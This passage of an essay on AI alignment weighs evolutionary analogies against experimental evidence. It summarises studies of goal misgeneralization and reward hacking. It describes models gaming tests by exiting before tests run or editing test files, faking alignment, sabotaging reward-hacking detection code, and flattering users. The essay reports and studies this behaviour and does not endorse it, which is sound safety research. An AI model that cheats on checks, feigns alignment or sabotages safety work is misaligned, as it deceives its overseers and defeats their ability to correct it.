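*The Evolution Argument Sucks* compares using the evolutionary analogy to estimating casualties in the present war in Ukraine from the average war. Almost any direct evidence about that war would be better. Researchers can now get direct evidence about AI systems by training them, placing them in new situations and seeing what they do.

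In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues published an early demonstration of *goal misgeneralization*, in which a system remains competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. They trained agents to play a video game called CoinRun, rewarding them for reaching a coin that was always at the far right end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, agents often ran past it to the end, still avoiding obstacles skillfully. In Lloyd and colleagues' terms, the trait is running to the end, E1 is the training levels and E2 is the altered ones. The researchers had a complete record of E1, which students of human evolution lack.

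In *reward hacking*, unlike in CoinRun, the reward itself is faulty, and the system learns to get a high score in a way its developers did not want. For instance, a programming model might make its code exit before any test runs, so that no test can fail.

In November 2025 researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported that such cheating could spread to other misbehavior. They gave a model information about ways to cheat, then used reinforcement learning on some of the company's real programming tasks, choosing ones that they knew were vulnerable. The model learned to cheat, and as it did so it also became worse on tests of other kinds of misconduct, although nobody had trained it to do those things:

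- When asked simple questions about its goals, it reasoned in about half of its responses about pretending to be aligned.
- When asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12 percent of the time.
- After standard safety training, it behaved well in chat-like tests but still misbehaved in some tasks that required it to act on its own.

The researchers also found that telling the model in the training prompt that cheating was acceptable in that setting reduced its broader misbehavior by 75 to 90 percent, even though it cheated in more than 99 percent of cases. The reward and the cheating were almost the same, but the prompt gave the cheating a different meaning. Comparing training with natural selection gave no reason to expect this result. A plausible explanation is that the model had learned from human text to associate forbidden cheating with other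 bad conduct.

The study does not show how often ordinary training produces such a model, because the researchers chose vulnerable tasks and gave the model information about cheating. But it complicates Pope's case for optimism. He expects that training a model to do something in one situation will mainly make similar actions more likely in similar situations. The Anthropic result is compatible with this, but few people would have guessed that cheating on a test was similar to sabotaging safety research. Predicting behavior with Pope's rule therefore requires knowing which actions are similar for the model.

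*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes work in which models that had learned low-stakes cheating from examples then cheated in new settings and, in some cases, misbehaved more broadly. *Countdown-Code* (2026) studies how the cheating begins, using tasks in which a model can edit both its solution and the file that tests it. One source it identifies is examples of cheating in the data used for fine-tuning, the stage in which developers train a model on sample answers. Researchers don't yet know whether such examples also lead to deliberate deception, or whether cheating spreads in the same way beyond programming.

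The remedy also has limits. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports an experiment with 103 programming problems whose tests were deliberately incorrect, so a model could pass them only by cheating. The researchers had also trained models on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behavior, but this did not prevent the wider misbehavior. Permissive documents evidently do not have the same effect as a permissive line in the prompt, even though the two may seem to convey the same message.

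### Early goals and varied training

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied simpler systems, where they could control the whole training history. They trained agents to reach an object of a certain color and shape in a maze. Twelve agents learned one goal each, and 96 learned two in sequence. They then placed every agent in mazes with two objects, covering 276 pairs, and recorded which object it reached first.

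The agents' choices were surprisingly consistent. Brown and Young used each agent's choices between some pairs of objects to score the objects, then used the scores to predict the agent's choices between the other pairs. The predictions were right about 90 percent of the time, although training had never rewarded consistent preferences between unfamiliar objects. Agents usually chose by shape more than by color. Preferences from the first stage of training often persisted through the second, and reversing the order of the stages could change the final preferences considerably.

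These results come from small networks in mazes, so the details may not apply to language models. But developers also train language models in stages, so researchers can check whether early goals persist in them too. The human evidence on early hardship is much harder to interpret, because researchers can't raise the same person again with the same experiences in a different order.

Another hypothesis drawn from biology is that if changing habitats favored flexible humans, varied training tasks might produce AI systems that behave well in new situations. In Brown and Young's experiment, agents whose goals had included a wider range of features later pursued more kinds of objects. This made them more general, but not necessarily more faithful to what a designer wanted.

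Results from CoinRun suggest that varied training helps when it separates the goal from what usually accompanies it. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in random places in a small share of the training levels, agents ignored it less often. Suppose the coin is somewhere unusual in 1 percent of levels, and an agent that always runs to the end misses it in all of them. The agent loses only 1 percent of the possible reward, so training puts little pressure on it to change. If the share were half, it would lose 50 percent. Changing the scenery in every level while leaving the coin at the end would add no pressure. Pleistocene climate swings were similar, because sweet food stayed scarce throughout them.

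Cultures are slowest to fix harms that are pleasant or take a long time to appear. Another hypothesis is that developers are likewise quick to remove faults that annoy users and slow to remove faults that users enjoy. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days because it had made the chatbot excessively flattering. If the hypothesis is right, milder flattery will last longer. Developers could test the hypothesis by comparing how quickly they correct faults that users like and faults that users dislike.

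AI could still be unsafe even if all of these hypotheses are false. Pope, Byrnes, and Barnett and colleagues give good reasons not to predict an AI system's aims from human evolution. This removes one argument for expecting misalignment, but it doesn't show that training will produce the intended aims. Kraus similarly says that the book's overall case remains unproven but that it is too early for skeptics to declare victory. The comparison with evolution doesn't affect how worrying the Anthropic experiment is, or how reassuring it would be to have a method that reliably prevented such behavior.
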